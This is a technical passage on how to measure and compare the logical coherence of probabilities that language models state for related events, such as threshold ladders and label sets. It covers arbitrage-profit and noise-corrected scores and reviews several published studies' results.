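
The simplest score is the share of neighbouring pairs of rungs that are in the wrong order. The solar ladder has exceedance probabilities of 0.85, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.25 for the thresholds 10, 20, 30 and 40. One of its three neighbouring pairs is reversed, so it scores 1/3. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports a share of this kind for what it calls dose-response pairs, and its five models all have rates between 28% and 33% in English. The sizes of their reversals could still differ greatly, because the score counts a reversal of 0.01 the same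 as one of 0.40.

The mean size of the reversals takes this into account. For a ladder with n rungs it is

mean reversal = (1/(n − 1)) Σ max(0, S(tᵢ₊₁) − S(tᵢ)).

A pair in the right order contributes zero. The solar ladder has one reversal of 0.04 among three pairs, so its mean is about 0.013. Averaging over only the reversed pairs would give 0.04, so a tester has to say which average they used. Li and colleagues average over all the pairs they check.

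Comparing only neighbouring rungs can understate a gradual rise. In a ladder with the answers 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, each neighbouring pair is out of order by 0.02, but the first and last answers are out of order by 0.04. Comparing every pair of rungs catches the larger gap, but no comparison of rungs can detect a range answer that doesn't fit.

### Additivity gaps

An additivity gap is the sum of the probabilities of the parts minus the probability of the whole. For the solar ladder's four range questions, the gaps found earlier were +0.05, −0.03, +0.19 and −0.09. Their signed mean is +0.03, and the mean of their absolute values is 0.09.

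The signed mean shows whether the parts tend to be too high or too low, and the absolute mean shows how large the gaps typically are. Li and colleagues found the same signed mean, +0.054, for the probabilities that Jev and Qwen3.8-27B stated for an event and its complement, but the absolute mean was 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen. Jev's gaps were therefore mostly in the same direction, while many of Qwen's cancelled out in the signed mean.

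The gaps can cancel completely. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example with four equally common pairs of answers for an event and its complement: (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The gaps are −0.5, +0.5, −0.25 and +0.25. The average answers, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent even though every pair is incoherent.

Gaps are hard to compare across checks because a sum with more terms includes more errors. Li and colleagues found that Jev's answers to "is it this label?" were too high by 0.047 on average. The sum for a label and its complement includes that excess once, but the sum for all three labels includes it three times, which produces the total of 1.14 mentioned earlier.

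One wrong answer can also create several gaps. "Above 30" is a part of "above 20" in the gap of +0.19 and the whole in the gap of −0.09. If the model had answered 0.50 instead of 0.64 for "above 30", both gaps would have been +0.05 and the reversal would have disappeared. Adding up the violations would count this one answer three times, so it is better to score all the answers together.

### Arbitrage profit

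A Dutch book against the solar ladder earned 0.19 with one ticket on each of three events. With a thousand tickets on each, it would earn 190, so without a limit on the bets the profit shows only whether a contradiction exists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses Dutch books as a yes-or-no test for this reason. To make the profit measure the contradiction's size, Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it pays if the event happens. Tickets bought and sold count equally towards the limit.

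The first step is to list the outcomes that the questions can distinguish. The solar ladder has five: up to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 40, and above 40. Let pᵢ be the model's answer to question i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if outcome j makes event i true and 0 if it doesn't. A stake of bᵢ on event i then earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j, where a negative bᵢ means selling. The arbitrage profit is the largest v for which some set of stakes satisfies

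Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ v for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. The absolute values become linear if we treat the amounts bought and sold as separate variables. Standard software solves it quickly, and Andrews notes that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of events and outcomes.

Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for a probability distribution π over the outcomes that comes as close as possible to the model's answers. It finds the smallest ε for which some π satisfies

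|Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every question i.

The sum Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ is the probability that π assigns to event i. So ε is the smallest number for which the tester can make the answers coherent by changing each one by at most ε.

The guaranteed profit can't exceed ε. Suppose a coherent set of answers exists within ε of the model's. At those coherent prices, no combination of bets wins in every outcome. Moving each price by at most ε changes the result by at most ε per unit staked, so no combination can guarantee more than ε at the model's prices. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that the bettor can always reach this limit.

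The solar ladder's arbitrage profit is 0.02 when only the four exceedance answers are used. The bettor buys half a ticket on "above 20" at 0.60 and sells half a ticket on "above 30" at 0.64. This earns 0.02, or 0.52 if the share ends between 20 and 30. In the dual, both answers move by 0.02 and meet at 0.62. For any ladder without range questions, the profit is half the largest reversal between any two rungs.

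Adding the ranges raises the profit to 0.19/3, or about 0.063. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on "above 20" and sells a third of a ticket on each of "20 to 30" and "above 30".

| Solar share | Buy "above 20" at 0.60 | Sell "20 to 30" at 0.15 | Sell "above 30" at 0.64 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | −0.200 | +0.050 | +0.213 | +0.063 |
| 20 to 30 | +0.133 | −0.283 | +0.213 | +0.063 |
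| Above 30 | +0.133 | +0.050 | −0.120 | +0.063 |

The dual confirms that no other combination does better. Moving these three answers by 0.063 gives 0.663 for "above 20", 0.087 for "20 to 30" and 0.577 for "above 30", which fit together. The other answers can then be set to 0.84 for "above 10", 0.277 for "above 40", and 0.16, 0.177 and 0.30 for the remaining ranges. None of these is more than 0.044 from the model's original answer.

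The profit depends on the size of a contradiction and on how many tickets it takes to exploit it:

| Contradiction | Gap | Tickets | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 30" is more probable than "above 20" | 0.04 | 2 | 0.020 |
| "Up to 10" and "above 10" sum to 1.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 |
| "10 to 20" and "above 20" fall short of "above 10" | 0.03 | 3 | 0.010 |
| "20 to 30" and "above 30" exceed "above 20" | 0.19 | 3 | 0.063 |
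| "30 to 40" and "above 40" fall short of "above 30" | 0.09 | 3 | 0.030 |
| All five parts sum to 1.12 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.024 |

Dividing by the number of tickets makes checks of different lengths comparable. In the earlier contradiction about stock returns, the parts fell short by 0.033, which divided by three tickets gives a profit of 0.011.

A profit of 0.063 also means that, for any coherent forecaster, at least one of the eight answers differs from the forecaster's by 6.3 percentage points or more. For comparison, the model that answers 0.5 to everything has a profit of 0.30 on this ladder, because its probabilities for the five parts sum to 2.5 instead of 1, and the excess of 1.5 is spread over five tickets.

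### How the limit on stakes changes the score

Because the total stake is limited, the bettor puts all of it on the most profitable combination. The score therefore doesn't reflect smaller contradictions elsewhere in the ladder. Andrews and Sarkar saw this when they put separate questions about two stocks into one program, and the combined profit was the larger of the two separate profits. A tester with fifty ladders should score each one separately and average the results, since one joint program would give only the worst ladder's score.

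Limiting the stake on each answer separately gives a score that adds up contradictions. If the bettor may stake up to 1 on each of the eight solar answers, the bet that earns 0.19 can be combined with one on "up to 10" and "above 10" that earns 0.05. The total of 0.24 equals the smallest total adjustment that makes the ladder coherent, an average of 0.03 per answer. Kato uses a weighted version of this score and credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with the link between total adjustment and betting profit. The summed score is more informative than arbitrage profit if a model has many small contradictions and the tester cares about all of them.

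A bettor's profit depends on how losses are limited, so profits from two studies are comparable only if both used the same limit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) studies bets placed before and after a model receives new information, and limits losses to what the losing side can pay. If the model's current probabilities are a distance D from those it expects to hold after updating, a bettor can be sure of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth. A distance of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.20.

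### Scores that give more weight to small probabilities

Arbitrage profit is the same for a reversal from 0.60 to 0.64 as for one from 0.01 to 0.05. For many decisions the second is far more serious, because it changes the estimated chance of a rare event by a factor of five. The top and bottom rungs of a ladder often have probabilities this close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues criticized earlier linear scores for this reason and proposed two alternatives.

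The first is a *logarithmic arbitrage score*. The model acts as a market maker that adjusts its price as the bettor trades, instead of selling any number of tickets at a fixed price. A bettor who moves the price of an event from q to p earns log p − log q if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The price gets worse for the bettor with each further trade, so the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. The score is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee across all the questions.

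For two rungs in the wrong order, with answers a and b, the bettor moves both prices to a common value in between. The score is then

−2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

If the two answers differ by a small amount g and lie near a probability p, the score is roughly g²/(4p(1 − p)), so doubling a reversal makes the score about four times as large. Because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, the same small reversal scores about 25 times as high near 0.01 as near 0.5. For checks that involve more answers, Paleka and colleagues mostly compute the score numerically.

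Their second proposal, the *frequentist score*, compares a contradiction with random sampling error. A forecaster that simulated the future n times and reported how often an event occurred would give answers with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the event's true probability. With 400 simulations, that is 0.024 for a probability of 0.62 but only 0.009 for 0.03. A reversal of 0.04 could easily be sampling error near 0.62 but is unlikely to be near 0.03.

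If the higher threshold has the larger answer b and the lower threshold has the smaller answer a, the score is

(b − a) / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

Pairs in the right order score zero. The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the logarithmic score is at least 0.01 or the frequentist score exceeds 0.129. They chose these tolerances so that giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its complement 0.6 is about at the limit.

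| Answers for the lower and higher threshold | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.0017 (passes) | 0.058 (passes) |
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.016 (fails) | 0.166 (fails) |

The reversal in the solar ladder would pass both tests. But if we include the answer for "20 to 30", the frequentist score for the three answers is about 0.25, nearly twice the tolerance.

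Both scores give extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, so they are sensitive to rounding there. Suppose a model gives 0 for "above 80" and 0.01 for "above 90". The logarithmic score is just over 0.01, so the pair fails, although the model may have rounded two nearly equal probabilities in different directions. Arbitrage profit is a safer score for ladders with answers in whole percentages.

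The frequentist score also doesn't measure how much a particular model's answers vary, so a model that always repeats its answers exactly gets the same allowance for noise as one whose answers change by 0.10 every time. The 400 simulations are a choice about how strict the test should be. Paleka and colleagues leave estimating a given forecaster's variance to future work.

### How often noise reverses a pair

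Suppose a model's probabilities are coherent on average, but each answer includes some random error. If the true difference between two neighbouring rungs is d and each answer has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the difference between the answers has mean d and standard deviation s√2. The answers are in the wrong order whenever this difference is negative, which happens with probability

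Φ(−d/(s√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If d and s are both 0.05, this is Φ(−0.707), or 24%. Almost a quarter of neighbouring pairs would then be reversed even though the model has no lasting contradiction.

The rate depends heavily on the spacing of the thresholds. The table assumes noise of 0.05 and a model whose exceedance probabilities fall evenly from 0.90 to 0.10:

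| Rungs | Difference between neighbours | Chance that a pair is reversed | Expected reversals per ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 17 | 0.05 | 24% | 3.8 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 39% | 15.5 |

The same model can look almost perfect or badly incoherent depending on which thresholds the tester chooses, so raw violation rates from studies with different spacing are not comparable. Averaging r repeated answers helps by reducing the noise from s to s/√r. With five repeats, a 24% chance of a violation falls to about 6%.

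Noise also increases absolute additivity gaps. With the same noise of 0.05, a coherent model's absolute gap would average about 0.06 for an event and its complement and 0.09 for five parts. Signed gaps would average zero, since positive and negative errors are equally likely.

These figures are only a rough guide, because stated probabilities don't closely follow a normal distribution. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-27B stated 960 probabilities but used only eight different values. A model like this may give the same answer many times and then jump to another round number, so it is better to measure the noise than to assume its size.

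### Separating noise from persistent violations

Li and colleagues measured noise by asking Jev every question twice. If g is the additivity gap in the first pass and g′ the gap in the second, any lasting contradiction appears in both and cancels in g − g′. Only noise remains. Because this difference contains the noise of two passes, its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single pass. The *repeat-noise floor* is therefore

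average of |g − g′| / √2.

It estimates the absolute gap that a coherent model with the same noise would show. If a second pass over the solar ladder gave a gap of 0.15 instead of 0.19, that ladder would contribute 0.04/√2, or about 0.028, to the average.

For Jev's answers to an event and its complement, the floor was 0.013 and the measured violation was 0.064, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.055 to 0.072. Random variation between identical requests therefore explains very little of the violation, and averaging the two passes reduced it only to 0.063.

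However, a model can give almost the same answer every time a question is repeated and still be sensitive to how the question is worded. Li and colleagues described the complement of a label in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", and Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the violation. They acknowledge that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording. The repeat-noise floor doesn't measure this sensitivity because it only compares answers to identical questions.

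In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) addresses the problem by asking some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The paper tests whether a model's probability for an event equals the average of its probabilities for that event in each possible case, weighted by the probability it gives each case. This test isn't a ladder, but the noise correction works for any gap that should be zero.

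The method treats the gap for item i in wording k as a lasting part μᵢ plus noise with variance σ². The variance of the three gaps for one item, averaged over all items, estimates σ². Averaging an item's three gaps removes most of the noise, but a variance of σ²/3 remains. Potash therefore computes

persistent violation² = average of (mean gap of item i)² − σ²/3,

and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Consider two ladders whose gaps in three wordings are as follows:

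| Ladder | Gaps in the three wordings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19, 0.13, 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.06, −0.06, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0036 |

The average variance is 0.00225, so σ is about 0.047. The average squared mean is 0.0128. Subtracting 0.00225/3 leaves 0.01205, whose square root gives a persistent violation of about 0.11. All of it comes from ladder A. Two of ladder B's three wordings produce contradictions, but in opposite directions, as we would expect from a coherent but unstable model. A reliable estimate would need many more than two items.

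Potash also divides the persistent violation into a *direction* (the average gap across all items) and a *spread* (the variation between items after removing noise). In the example these are 0.08 and 0.075, and their squares sum to about 0.012. A large direction suggests a general bias, such as overestimating every range, while a large spread means the violations differ from item to item.

The correction can change how models compare. In Potash's test, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average absolute gap of 0.26 in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). (Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.) After the correction, the persistent violation was 0.11 for GLM (interval 0 to 0.25) and 0.28 for Gemini (interval 0.10 to 0.40). Only Gemini's violation is clearly above zero, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it is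 larger than GLM's.

Log-odds share the logarithmic score's advantage of giving more weight to differences near 0 and 1, but they are undefined for some of the probabilities a ladder can imply. The solar ladder's exceedance answers, for example, imply a probability of −0.04 for "20 to 30". Potash limits all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, but the choice of limits can change the result. When Li and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.05 and 0.95, the measured difference between Jev and Qwen fell from 1.74 to 1.24. Gaps in plain probabilities need no such limits, and the correction applies to them unchanged.

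Potash's noise estimate has limits too. Potash asked each wording only once, so σ² combines variation between wordings with variation between identical requests, and separating the two would require repeating each wording. The wordings also differ only in their opening phrase, and larger changes might reveal more instability. Some of what the method classifies as persistent could therefore depend on the question's phrasing.

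### What to report

The main figure should be the average arbitrage profit per ladder, reported with the number and spacing of the thresholds. A tester who repeats the questions can compute this profit in two ways. Scoring each pass and averaging the scores shows how incoherent the answers from a single pass typically are. Averaging the answers before scoring them removes much of the noise, so the result is closer to the incoherence that persists across passes. Both are worth reporting, along with the signed additivity gaps, which show the direction of any bias.

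Readers also need to know how often violations are large enough to matter, which requires a tolerance fixed in advance. Fan and colleagues used 0.02 for market prices, while Li and colleagues used 0.05 for model answers. A tolerance reduces the effect of noise on the rate but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example with d and s both 0.05, 24% of pairs are reversed, and 8% are reversed by more than 0.05.

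The noise floor should be in the same units as the violation. For additivity gaps, the tester can calculate it with Li and colleagues' formula. Reversal rates and arbitrage profits can't be negative, so noise doesn't cancel out in them and the tester has to simulate the floor. The tester takes the coherent answers nearest to the model's averages, adds random errors of the size seen in the repeats, and scores the result, repeating this many times with new errors. The average score is roughly what noise alone would produce.

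Confidence intervals should treat each quantity as one observation, however many questions it has. Twenty ladders with eight rungs each contain 560 pairs of rungs, but a single answer that is too low can affect seven of them. Treating the pairs as independent would make the intervals much too narrow. A *clustered bootstrap* avoids this by drawing twenty ladders at random from the original twenty, with replacement, keeping all the answers for each ladder together, and recomputing the score. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

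Related quantities may also need to be resampled together. Andrews and Sarkar resample whole dates because two stocks can move together on the same day, and Fan and colleagues group their deadline ladders into 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran. Potash resamples 83 checks individually, although they come from only 57 items and some share answers, so the resulting intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Ladders about solar power in twenty European countries would raise the same problem, because a model that misjudges the price of panels could make similar errors for every country.

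## How often models contradict themselves

Language models often contradict themselves when they give probabilities for related events in separate sessions. Published failure rates range from 0% to more than 85%, largely because researchers tested different rules and counted failures differently. There is little direct evidence about threshold ladders, since only two of the five studies in this table vary the threshold on one quantity.

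| Study | Questions | Threshold ladder? | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | One event implies another | A few pairs may be | Logarithmic score of at least 0.01 | 7% to 27% of pairs |
| *From Prompts to Posteriors* | Ten quantities with six thresholds each | Yes, without ranges | Any reversal within a ladder | More than half of the question sets for almost every model and rule |
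| Andrews and Sarkar | 14 events built from three thresholds | Yes, with ranges | No cut-off, as they measure arbitrage profit | Mean profit of 0.002 to 0.199 |
| *OptimismBench* | One event with four strengths of evidence | No | Not stated | 28% to 33% of pairs in English |
| Li and colleagues | Three labels, of which exactly one applies | No | Wrong order by more than 0.05 | 8.4% of checks for Jev, 14.5% for Qwen3.8-27B |

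In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind, putting 50 monotonicity questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked for values in different years instead of probabilities, and they scored each type of rule with its own formula. Paleka and colleagues point out that separate formulas leave no clear way to compare one rule with another.

### Events that imply other events

Paleka and colleagues generated related questions automatically. They started from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, 2,621 that language models wrote from news articles, and 900 invented questions about events up to 2028. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them would mostly resolve "yes". To balance this, the researchers had a model change the details, for example from a Tesla software upgrade in China to a Ford one in the United States.

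GPT-4o then turned the base questions into logically related sets. When a rule needed two base questions, a model rated how sensible each combination was, and only the best 200 of 2,000 went into the test. A further check rejected sets without the intended relation. One example in the instructions for this check is that "at least half the world's population will live in Asia" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the size of the world's population is uncertain. Another example is a two-rung ladder, in which an epidemic with more than 15 infections per 100,000 people implies one with more than 10. Some of the implication pairs in the test may therefore be short ladders, but the results don't separate them from the rest.

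The models answered every question separately. A pair failed if its logarithmic score was at least 0.01, which corresponds to a reversal of about 0.10 for probabilities near 0.5 and about 0.06 for probabilities near 0.1. The table shows how often pairs failed for four combinations of model and question set.

| Model and questions | Implication | Additivity | Event and complement | Two wordings of one question |
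|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, forecasting sites | 27% | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| o1-mini, news | 18% | 63% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, news | 10% | 75% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning, 2028 | 7% | 58% | 49% | 37% |

The additivity column tests whether the probability of "P or Q" equals the probability of P plus that of "Q but not P". If P is "above 30" and Q is "above 20", this is the rule for a range on a ladder. With the frequentist score and its tolerance, o1-mini failed this check even more often, on 79% and 80% of the sets. But some failures may come from misreading, because the questions were harder to read than a ladder's. They combined two separate events, such as a US law on AI in energy management and a national AI policy in Canada.

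Much of the implication failure rate could come from sensitivity to wording. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini's answers to two wordings of the same question differed by more than the tolerance in 56% of pairs. If an implied event were barely more probable than the event that implies it, the same instability would put their probabilities in the wrong order about half as often, in 28% of pairs. The measured rate was 27%. The implication rate is also below half the rewording rate in the other three rows. These results show that separately obtained answers often conflict, but they don't show that the models misjudge which event implies the other.

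### Thresholds on one quantity

Andrews and Sarkar provide the best evidence on true ladders because they asked 15 models the same 14 questions about the same 100 stock-days. The models include several versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. GPT-OSS-120B's score is an average over five separately scored passes, so it is comparable with the scores of the other 14 models, which answered everything once.

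Mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.1994 means that, on average, at least one of the 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 was almost as incoherent as a model that answers 0.5 to all 14 questions, which has a profit of 0.25.

Sampling error explains few of the differences in profit between the fifteen models. For 101 of the 105 pairs of models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The models differed far less in accuracy.

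GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent about the distant future. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, nearly four times the next-day figure. The profit did not grow steadily with distance. Andrews and Sarkar also had to explain in these prompts which day they meant and tell the model to assume that the stock was still listed, so the extra text may account for some of the increase.

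The ladders in *From Prompts to Posteriors* are closer to questions people might ask, since they concern things like house prices and film scores. But the study has only ten ladders and three models, too few to estimate a rate precisely. If a model's probabilities contradict each other on six of the ten ladders, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of contradiction is about 26% to 88%.

### What *OptimismBench* measures

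*OptimismBench* mainly tests whether models give consistent probabilities for an event and its complement. It describes 60 everyday situations, such as a clothing shop considering selling online, and asks for the probability of success and, in a separate message, of failure. Models answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, so the two answers should sum to 100. The average sum was above 100 for 14 of the 16 models, reaching 116.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had averages below 100, at 94.9 and 92.3. When the description stated the probability outright, the models repeated it and the sums were correct.

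The paper misleadingly calls a sum above 100 "optimistic". The sum stays the same if the probabilities for success and failure are swapped, so it can show that they are inconsistent but not which one is too high. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average of about 57 and failure about 56, which looks more like a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions than like optimism.

The benchmark's *dose-response* questions resemble a ladder, but they vary the evidence instead of the threshold. Each set has four steps of increasingly strong evidence, and the probability should move in one direction throughout. The paper prints no example, but a set might ask how likely a student is to pass after one hour of study, then after five, ten and twenty. The 96 questions would form 24 such sets with 72 neighbouring pairs, which matches the number of pairs the paper reports. In English, the share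 of pairs in which the probability moved the wrong way ranged from 27.8% (Mistral Large) to 33.3% (Gemini Flash 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) among the five models tested. Across ten languages, the rates for the three models tested in all of them ranged from 26% to 47%.

Unlike a threshold ladder, which changes the event and keeps the evidence fixed, a dose-response set asks about the same event with different evidence each time. The set's four answers describe four different situations, so they can't contradict each other or allow a Dutch book. A reversal is a mistake only if each new piece of evidence makes the outcome more likely, and a model's probabilities could reasonably differ from what the question writer expected.

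The paper also doesn't specify whether it counts equal answers as reversals, applies a tolerance, or averages repeated answers before comparing them. If ties count, a model that answers 70, 70, 75 and 80 fails one pair in three, which is as high as any of the English rates. Without a noise estimate, we can't tell how many reversals would disappear if the model answered again.

The same five models rarely made *conjunction errors*, where "A and B" gets a higher probability than A alone. The rate was zero for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Because "A and B" implies A, this test is much closer than the dose-response test to a ladder's monotonicity rule. But all the rates are multiples of 5%, so each model was probably tested on only about 20 comparisons. A model with a true error rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of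 making no errors in 20 comparisons.

*OptimismBench* concludes that training after the initial stage improves single-step coherence more readily than consistency over several steps of reasoning. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two tests differ in more than their number of steps. A conjunction error always violates the rules of probability, while a dose-response reversal can be consistent with them.

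### Three exclusive labels

Li and colleagues tested Jev with labels instead of thresholds. They used 100 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, and 60 medical research questions with passages that may support "yes", "no" or neither. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. A tenth question asked which label is correct. They asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B the questions one at a time.

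If the label is "entailment", it is not "contradiction", so "entailment" cannot be more probable than "not contradiction". Each item allows twelve checks of this kind. Jev's probabilities were in the wrong order by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and the average reversal over all checks was 0.013. For Qwen, using the probability it assigned to the word "yes", 14.5% of checks were in the wrong order by more than 0.05, and the average reversal was 0.033.

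Jev did much worse on sums. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items, with an average total of 1.14. Qwen's average total was too low, at 0.71. Another check, which is closer to the range rule of a ladder, compares the answer for "X or Y" with the sum of the answers for X and Y. Jev's answer for "X or Y" was on average 0.137 lower than that sum.

Jev's reversal rate is low partly because the order checks were easy. In a coherent set of answers, the three labels' probabilities average 1/3 and their complements' average 2/3, so a typical check has a wide margin for error. The probabilities for neighbouring rungs of a ladder may differ by only 0.05, so Jev could reverse them much more often.

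Putting all ten questions in one request did not make Jev more coherent. Its average gap for a label and its complement stayed at 0.064. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events together. Jev's lack of improvement might be because it can't use one answer to calculate another, but its architecture is not public.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

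An average of these results would be meaningless, because the studies measure different things: the share of ladders with a reversal, the share of pairs, or the size of a betting profit. Even within one experiment, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. In the test by Li and colleagues, Jev's answers for a label and its complement added up to more than 0.1 above or below 1 in 19.0% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for Qwen's stated probabilities. But Qwen's average gap was 0.122, about twice Jev's, because its failures were much larger.

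The average gap also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities and which questions they ask. Qwen's average gap was 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the probability of the word "yes" instead of a stated number. Jev's average gap was 0.142 when its answer for the label was less than 0.2 from 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. A test made up mostly of near-certain events would therefore make the same model look about eight times as coherent as a test of uncertain ones.

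A model's consistency on one kind of question can be a poor guide to its consistency on another. In the stock-return test, a bettor's profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002, the lowest for any of the 15 models. On the everyday situations in *OptimismBench*, the same model's probabilities for success and failure summed to 106.3% on average, rather than 100%. A bettor could use that gap to make an average profit of at least 0.03 per unit staked, about fifteen times as much. The stock questions included 60 past returns that the model could count, but the everyday situations came with no such data.

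Betting scores from different studies can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues mention a public audit called Jevify, which used 4,749 families of related questions and found a guaranteed loss of 0.081 for Jev. That is almost 40 times GPT-OSS-120B's profit on stock returns, but the questions differed, and the limit on bets may have too.

### Newer models and larger sets of questions

Newer models are not reliably more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent on stock returns than later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they haven't shown this ranking would hold with other prompts. In the test by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the implication check on news questions more often than the slightly older GPT-4o-mini, although it did better on additivity.

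Some evidence also suggests that models have improved on simple rules. Li and colleagues cite a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for events and their complements summed to almost exactly 1. But none of the five studies in the table gave the same questions to models from 2023 and from 2026, so their rates can't be read as a trend.

The evidence that more logical connections lead to more incoherence is stronger, though it comes from one model. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked the usual 14 questions about each. They then added 16 questions about combinations, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. This raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the profit in the single-stock baseline. Questions that linked returns on up to four successive days also raised the mean profit.

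Some of that increase could come from having more answers. But the connections between questions also matter, as the earlier comparison of eight linked questions with eight dispersed ones showed.

### Order and sums

Models break additivity more often than monotonicity. In every row of the results from Paleka and colleagues, the violation rate for additivity is at least twice the rate for implication, and Jev's errors were much larger for sums than for order. *OptimismBench* fits this pattern too. The models mostly passed its conjunction test, which is its closest equivalent to a ladder's order rule, but their probabilities for success and failure usually missed a total of 100% by several points. *OptimismBench* also found many dose-response reversals, but that test is less similar to the order rule.

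Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a monotonicity rule allows any answers in the right order, while an additivity rule requires an exact sum. Suppose a model is coherent on average, but each answer has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two rungs that should differ by 0.10 will be in the wrong order by more than 0.05 in only 2% of cases. A range and a rung that should add up to another rung will miss by more than 0.05 in 56% of cases. Since the same noise produces both rates, a low reversal rate alone doesn't show that a model is better at ordering its answers than at making them add up.

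But noise of this kind can't explain Jev's results. It would make the three labels' probabilities sum to less than 1 about as often as to more than 1, and Jev's total was above 1 for all but one item. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events test both kinds of rule on a single quantity, but the paper reports only one profit for all the events together, so it doesn't show how large the difference between the order and sum rules is on a true ladder.

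## Finding out why the answers do not fit

A score measures how badly a ladder's answers contradict each other, but doesn't identify the cause. For example, if the probabilities for a ladder's five parts sum to 1.30, the model may lean towards "yes", or it may pull every probability towards 50%. To tell such causes apart, a tester compares different kinds of question and then changes one feature of the test at a time. The table shows how each cause would, on average, affect the answers of a model that was otherwise coherent.

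| Cause | Order of the rungs | Event plus complement | Sum of five parts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | Sometimes reversed | 1 | 1 | Average many repeats |
| New reasoning for each question | Sometimes reversed | Irregular | Irregular | Give every session the same evidence and estimate |
| Lean of 0.06 towards "yes" | Correct | 1.12 | 1.30 | Ask about complements |
| Pull towards 50%, with e = 0.1 | Correct | 1 | 1.30 | Ask about ranges |
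| Anchoring on the threshold | Usually correct | About 1 | Usually above 1 | Mention the same numbers in every question |

The solar ladder's gaps were +0.05, −0.03, +0.19 and −0.09. A steady lean or pull would not produce both positive and negative gaps, so noise or changing reasoning is the more likely explanation.

### Noise and new reasoning

Noise is the easiest cause to test for, because averaging repeated answers shrinks the gaps it causes. Li and colleagues ruled out noise as the main cause for Jev by asking every question twice.

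Averaging repeated answers may not help if the model works out a new estimate for each question. It might extend the recent growth of solar power when asked about 20%, but start from the government's target when asked about 30%. Each approach could give a stable answer when repeated, so the contradiction would persist, though its direction would vary from ladder to ladder.

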